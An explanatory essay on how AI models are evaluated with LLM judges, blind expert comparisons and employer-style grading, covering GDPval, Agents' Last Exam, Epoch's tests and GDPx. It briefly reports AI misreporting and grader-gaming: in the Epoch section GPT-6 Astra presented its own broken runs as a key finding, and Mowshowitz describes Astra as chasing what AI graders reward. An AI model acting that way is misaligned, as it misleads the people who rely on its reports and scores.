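Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how much a judge can save even with the best possible correction. They measure the saving by the factor by which the judge in effect multiplies the number of verified answers:

factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²).

Here ρ is the correlation between the truth and the judge's verdict. For chatbot X, ρ² is about 0.38, so the factor can't exceed 1.6, however many answers the judge grades.

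Their main result is that a judge can at best halve the number of verified answers needed if it agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system it grades answers correctly. Under these conditions, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the factor is at most 2.

For example, if a system and its judge are each right 90% of the time, then out of 100 answers the system gets ten wrong and the judge misgrades ten. The most useful such judge catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten right ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. It reduces the number of verified answers needed by a factor of 1.8. If the judge's ten mistakes are passing the ten wrong answers, it passes everything and doesn't reduce that number at all.

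The proof assumes that truth and verdicts are yes-or-no and that the verified answers are a random sample. It also covers only methods that are right on average and don't use information about individual questions, such as their difficulty. For verdicts expressed as probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.

These conditions are common at the frontier, where a new model may be better than any model available to judge it. Uncorrected scores can also be least accurate there. Suppose several new models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong. If the benchmark scores them against the judge's answers, each extra right answer counts as an error, and the ranking is reversed. Verified answers can correct the ranking, but using the judge does little to reduce how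 many the benchmark's maker needs.

Dorner and colleagues tested models from 2024 and earlier on two benchmarks and found factors above 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Most other factors were well below 2. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, it rose slightly above 2 for the weaker Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each rarely raised the factor above 2 for leading models.

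The limit rises as the judge becomes more accurate relative to the system. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the factor can reach 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, the factor can reach 20. Large savings are therefore possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, for example when the judge has a correct reference answer.

Dorner and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to human graders. If a benchmark's maker hires online workers who are less accurate than the model they grade, the workers' verdicts can replace at most half of the experts' checks, no matter how many workers there are.

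## Do judged scores predict results on real work?

A pharmacist can verify that an answer about drugs is right, but a right answer helps a patient only if she understands it and acts on it. To find out whether higher scores go with better results for patients, a benchmark's maker needs an outside criterion, a result that the judge didn't produce. For chatbots that give drug advice, it could be the share of each chatbot's users who later take drugs A and B together. If that share is consistently smaller for chatbots with higher judged scores, the scores predict something that matters outside the benchmark.

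Results like this are slow to collect, and researchers have rarely compared them with judged scores. Most studies instead use a second judgment, made after someone has carried out the work or tried to use it. The second judges can also be wrong, but they have seen things the first judges had to guess.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University asked in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* whether a model could match specialists at proposing research. They paid 49 language technology researchers to each write a proposal on one of seven topics. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic. Software removed near-duplicates, leaving about 200 per topic, and an AI ranker picked the best. A model then rewrote all the human and AI proposals in a uniform style, and 79 specialists scored them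 from 1 to 10 without knowing who or what had written them.

The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ones 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The reviewers rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible (6.34 against 6.61), but that difference could be due to chance. They also agreed poorly with one another. When the team used half of the reviews to sort ideas into the best and the worst, the other half matched that sorting only 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best AI judge the team tried reached 53%.

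A year later, in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the same three researchers tested whether the ratings predicted how well the ideas would turn out in practice. They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either a human or an AI. Each spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a four-page paper, which other specialists reviewed blind. Scores for novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas. The AI ideas no longer scored higher, and on many of the measures the human ideas did, although 43 projects are too few to be sure of that reversal.

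A reader of a proposal can't tell whether the method will beat a simple alternative, so it makes sense that effectiveness scores changed. The drop in novelty scores is harder to explain, because running an experiment doesn't make an idea less new. Perhaps the full papers made the resemblance to earlier work easier to notice, or reviewers lowered every score because the results were disappointing. The way the AI ideas were chosen may also have contributed. The ranker had picked them from thousands for how good they looked as proposals, and some of that appeal probably had nothing to do with whether they would work.

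The final scores were still opinions. A reviewer can like a paper because it is well written, and a weak programmer can spoil a good idea. The study also didn't follow up on whether other scientists used the findings. But the experiments did measure how much each method improved on existing ones, which doesn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. Comparing the reviewers' forecasts of effectiveness with those measurements would be a stricter test, though to be fair it would have to put improvements on very different problems on the same scale.

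Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so these studies can't be used to judge the ideas of current models. But they show that experts rating blind can score one group of proposals higher than another, and that the advantage can disappear once people try the proposals.

### GDPval asks professionals to choose

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on something they had produced in their jobs, and supplied their own version for comparison. Other professionals in the same occupation then saw the human version and a model's version without labels, and picked the better one or called it a tie. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under half of the comparisons.

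OpenAI's test ranked a competitor's model, Claude, above the company's own GPT-5, which is some evidence that OpenAI didn't tilt the test in its own favor. But OpenAI also reported that Claude was strongest on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. Graders who cared less about layout might have ranked GPT-5 above Claude.

Blind comparison with a professional's work is a better test than comparing two chatbots, because the better of two chatbot answers may still be bad. But a win over the professional doesn't show that a client would have accepted the work. Both versions of a legal brief might miss the same precedent, or the model's version might win on clarity but contain an error that loses the case.

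OpenAI also built an automated grader, a model that predicts which version the experts would choose. Its predictions matched the experts' choices 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If chance agreement is about 50%, the grader is 16 points above chance and the experts are 21 points above. Even a grader that reached 71% might only be reproducing the experts' preference for good layout. OpenAI offered the grader as an experimental service and said it wasn't reliable enough to replace the experts.

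Others have used AI judges anyway because hiring 44 kinds of professional for every new model is impractical. In January 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis began running models on the 220 tasks that OpenAI had published. An AI judge compares the models' outputs, and the firm converts the verdicts into chess-style ratings. Unlike the original score, which compared models with human professionals, these ratings only compare models with one another.

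OpenAI still uses its own version of GDPval. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists "DGPval v2 (internal)", presumably a misspelled successor, among the benchmarks in the company's launch charts for GPT-6.2 in November. If the tasks are internal, outsiders can't have their own experts grade the same work.

The tasks also differ from real jobs, whoever grades them. In a February 2026 report on benchmarks of economic value, Brand and Burnham of Epoch AI expected progress on them to come with real gains in usefulness, but considered the tasks too self-contained to indicate full automation. A GDPval task comes with instructions and the necessary files, whereas an employee often has to work out which files matter and what the client wants, and may have to ask.

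### Agents' Last Exam grades the work by code

Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, presented Agents' Last Exam in 2026 as a test with "No vibes. No human judges." According to her description, quoted in *AI #172*, every task comes from a real project that an expert had already completed, and the test's makers adapted each one so that a program can grade it. More than 300 experts contributed, and the tasks span 55 non-physical occupations from a US government classification.

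This removes the judge's taste from the score. Anyone can also rerun the grading and get the same result, which helps when models are close. In a later post, Song put Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and a coding model called Composer 2.5 in the same performance cluster, at about $15.70, $3.80 and $1.33 per task. A buyer can act on the twelvefold difference between the highest and lowest prices more confidently if the scores don't reflect a judge's preference for one company's prose.

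But someone has to choose what the program checks, and that choice can leave out much of the original project. Suppose a hospital asks a pharmacist to review the drugs its patients take and write a memo for the nurses. A program can check whether the review lists every dangerous pair of drugs, but it's harder to check whether a nurse on a busy night would understand the memo, or whether the pharmacist was right to put one warning at the top and another in the appendix. The exam will also exclude projects with nothing a program can check, so even a model that passed every task might struggle with the parts of these occupations that are hard to check.

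A score from an automated check can therefore overstate how much of the work is finished. METR found that none of the AI code its staff reviewed was ready for use, even code that had passed every test. The score can also be too low if the check expects one file format or method and the model chose another that a client would have accepted. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026) reports on a Berkeley benchmark, apparently this one, on which agents completed about one task in four. In the headline, a failed check counts as a failed job. The experts who did the original projects could test how often that is true by reviewing a sample of passes and failures and marking which they would have delivered.

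### Would an employer accept the work?

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave models parts of his own work and counted a task as complete only if he would want to use the result. One task was to move an article from Google Docs to two websites. OpenAI's browser agent moved some of the article but handled the footnotes badly. Ho estimated a 10% chance that a model would do the whole task by the end of 2026.

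In October 2026 Epoch expanded this into a regular test. Mantell and Stewart report that six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, from graphic design to planning research. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and got about the same background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, without human help. Staff then graded the results with the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work.

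The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, stress that a task scored at 65% is still a failure, because they would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if a person had submitted it. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on reply length so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Its report then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing. A rubric could still give that report points for a clear question, working code and a tidy chart.

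The average share of criteria met doesn't show how much of the work is usable. If a model meets nine of ten criteria on each of ten tasks, it scores 90% but may have produced nothing that anyone can use without repairs. If it meets every criterion on nine tasks and none on the tenth, it also scores 90%, but nine of its outputs are ready to use. Someone deciding how many tasks to hand over to a model needs to know how many of its outputs were acceptable.

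Arguably the strongest evidence from the October test is a basic chart-making task that Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, and people there rely on the charts, which is better evidence than a grade. Removing the task also affects the average score. If the remaining 11 tasks average 65% and the chart task would have scored 100%, keeping it would raise the average to 68%. A benchmark that drops each task once models can do it will keep showing that models fall short, no matter how much work they have taken over.

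### The same two models in a different order

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, though the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings.

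GDPx, another test of professional work, ranks the same two models in the opposite order. The research firm SemiAnalysis released it in November, with 206 tasks from 14 specialized partners. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they consider it bad at software engineering.

| Test | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |
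|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Roughly tied |
| GDPx | Astra ahead |
| Epoch's own tasks, graded by hand | Fable ahead by 17 points |

These results needn't contradict each other. Kan and colleagues criticize GDPval and Agents' Last Exam for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from an official list of occupations. For their own benchmark, they left out government and real estate and chose 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading. Astra's biggest gain over Fable was in the alignment field, where it scored 37.6% to Fable's 9.3%. According to a SemiAnalysis post that Mowshowitz quotes, much of that gain came from health care and insurance tasks in which Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't leak personal data. If all 11 fields count equally, alignment contributes about 2.6 points to Astra's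 overall lead, though it might matter more to an insurer than everything else on the list and not at all to Epoch's designers.

"Real work" covers more than one thing, so a score that predicts results at a chip company may not predict them at a research group that publishes charts.

Mowshowitz explains Astra's weaknesses less charitably. He considers the model "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly", which might not be what the user wanted, and says most of the feedback he has seen was negative. His explanation would fit a model that does well on benchmarks and worse with a human employer. But it is an impression from users' comments, and the index on which Astra ties with Fable combines many kinds of benchmark, not only judged ones. One could test the explanation by having an AI judge and Epoch's staff grade the same outputs with the same criteria, then checking whether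 the judge's scores exceed the staff's by more for Astra than for Fable.

Hong also found that models preferred their own output to better human work. This may reflect a failure to recognize what made the human work better rather than self-preference, in which case the models might also have preferred another model's mediocre output. Either way, a model that ranks its own chart above the designer's better one has little basis for revising it and would be a poor judge for this benchmark.

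### Eleven tasks and one employer

The number of tasks limits what the 17-point gap can show. Suppose a test has 11 tasks, as in October, and the difference between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference is then plus or minus 17 points, so a 17-point lead would be barely distinguishable from chance. With 44 such tasks, the interval would shrink to about plus or minus 8 points. The real variation could be smaller or larger, and tasks in the same area probably resemble each other, so 11 tasks would provide less information than 11 independent ones.

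Epoch is both the employer and the grader. This helps because its staff know what they need and would have to deal with the consequences of a bad chart. But Epoch has a house style and unusually demanding readers, so another company might have accepted the cluttered graphic that Fable 5.1 produced in October. Staff may also have a stake in the answer when the question is whether a model can replace them. If they know a machine did the work, they may look harder for faults, or grade it more leniently because they are impressed.

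Another organization could grade the same outputs, mixed with work by human employees and with no names attached. Human first drafts would almost certainly miss some of the criteria too. In METR's blind review, maintainers rejected some human code that projects had already merged. Epoch's comparison with a contractor is therefore more useful than the distance from 100%.

### A judge can agree with the labels and still choose badly

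People often use a judge to make decisions as well as to grade. For example, a developer may have a model write four answers to each question and show the user the one with the highest score. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested whether judge scores that correlate with reference scores also lead to good choices.

A high correlation between judged and true scores can mislead because all models tend to answer some questions well and others badly. Suppose two answers to an easy question have true scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and two answers to a hard question have true scores of 0.3 and 0.2. A judge gives both easy answers 9 out of 10 and both hard answers 3. The judge's scores have a 0.99 correlation with the true scores, but they can't be used to pick the better answer to either question because both answers get the same score.

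Landesberg found a milder version of this in 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-5 scored four answers to each prompt from 0 to 100. Across all the answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, because most of the variation in both sets of scores (74% of the judge's and 81% of the reference) was between prompts. To measure how much the judge helped, Landesberg calculated

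recovery = (quality of judge's choices − quality of random choices) / (quality of best choices − quality of random choices).

A judge that always picks the best answer has a recovery of 100%, and one that picks at random has 0%. GPT-5's recovery was 21%, and it picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time. In one of Landesberg's examples, the four answers deserve scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random choice is worth 0.74 on average. With a recovery of 21%, the judge's choice would be worth about 0.78, compared with 0.90 for the best answer.

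One cause was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt got equal scores in about two-thirds of comparisons. Asking the judge directly which of two answers was better reduced ties from 59.8% to 3.9% on 7,000 pairs and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. These figures include 500 easy pairs with a deliberately bad answer. Where scoring had produced a tie but the reference scores differed, the judge chose correctly 78.5% of the time when asked directly. In stricter tests with four answers, the gains were less consistent.

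The judge's correlation was only moderate to begin with. The four answers also came from closely related Llama models, so choosing among them was harder than choosing between a strong model's answer and a weak one's. The reference scores came from an earlier project, and nobody checked whether users got more done with the higher-scoring answers.

Landesberg accepts that an overall correlation can be appropriate for comparing whole models across many prompts. Averaging helps because a small advantage on each prompt can add up to a reliable ranking if the judge's errors are unrelated to which model wrote the answer. But if every model answers the same prompts, a prompt's difficulty affects them all and can't help to rank them. So the part of the 0.47 correlation that comes from recognizing hard prompts isn't evidence that the judge ranks models correctly either.

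A judge's prompt can help with one decision and hurt another. Usami and colleagues also tried a strict prompt on pairs in which one answer met exactly one more requirement than the other, and it again made the judge declare more ties. Qwen2.5-32B picked the better answer 94% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 50% with the strict one, and called the rest ties. When both answers met the same number of requirements, the judge wrongly preferred one of them 26% of the time with the ordinary prompt and never with the strict one.

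A hospital that uses this judge to decide when to replace its approved drug advice with a new draft may want the strict prompt, because every replacement takes up a pharmacist's time. A tie doesn't help a chatbot that has to show the patient one of two drafts. If the chatbot breaks ties at random, it will show the better draft 75% of the time with the strict prompt and at least 94% of the time with the ordinary one. Usami and colleagues suggest writing down how bad each kind of error would be before choosing a judge, but they haven't tested this in a working product.

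A randomized trial would directly test whether judged scores predict results on real work. A chatbot's developer could show half of users the draft that the judge prefers and the other half a draft chosen at random, then compare how many users in each group solved their problem. The trial would need a measure of success other than a thumbs-up, because a thumbs-up would only show that the judge can predict approval.

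### How many systems make a convincing correlation?

Researchers need judged scores and outside results for many systems to show that a judged score predicts results in general. Each of Epoch's tests included six models, which is too few. With six models, a correlation of 0.8 between judged scores and outside results has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.98, which includes zero. With 30 models, the interval for the same correlation is 0.62 to 0.90.

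Versions of one model tend to have the same strengths, and a judge tends to be biased about them in the same way, so 30 versions of three models don't count as 30 independent systems. A study should include systems from several developers, built in several ways, including some that the judge hasn't helped to train.

The range of quality matters as much as the number. Suppose the systems' true quality has a standard deviation of 10 points and the judge's errors have one of 5. The correlation between score and quality is

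10 / √(10² + 5²) = 0.89.

Among the leading systems, the standard deviation of quality might be only 2 points. If the judge's errors still have a standard deviation of 5 points, the correlation falls to 2 / √(2² + 5²), or 0.37. A study that includes some very weak models can therefore report a high correlation for a judge that is nearly useless to a customer choosing between the top two. Researchers should report the correlation among the leading systems separately. Adding tasks will raise that correlation if the errors are random, but reducing the errors from 5 points to 1 takes 25 times as many tasks. Adding tasks won't remove a steady preference for one company's style.

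Time is another trap. Newer models are better at almost everything, so nearly any two measures of AI will rise together, including a judge's opinion of poems and the share of software bugs that a model fixes. Suppose judged scores and results on real work have a correlation of 0.8, while their correlations with the models' release dates are 0.9 and 0.85. The correlation that remains after adjusting for release date is

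(0.8 − 0.9 × 0.85) / √((1 − 0.9²)(1 − 0.85²)) = 0.15.

In that case, a customer could predict results almost as well from a model's release date as from its judged score. A convincing study would show that the judged score improves predictions for models released at about the same time, and would compare it with a readily available alternative, such as a general capability index. The researchers should also publish their predictions before collecting the results, and the people measuring the results shouldn't know the judged scores.
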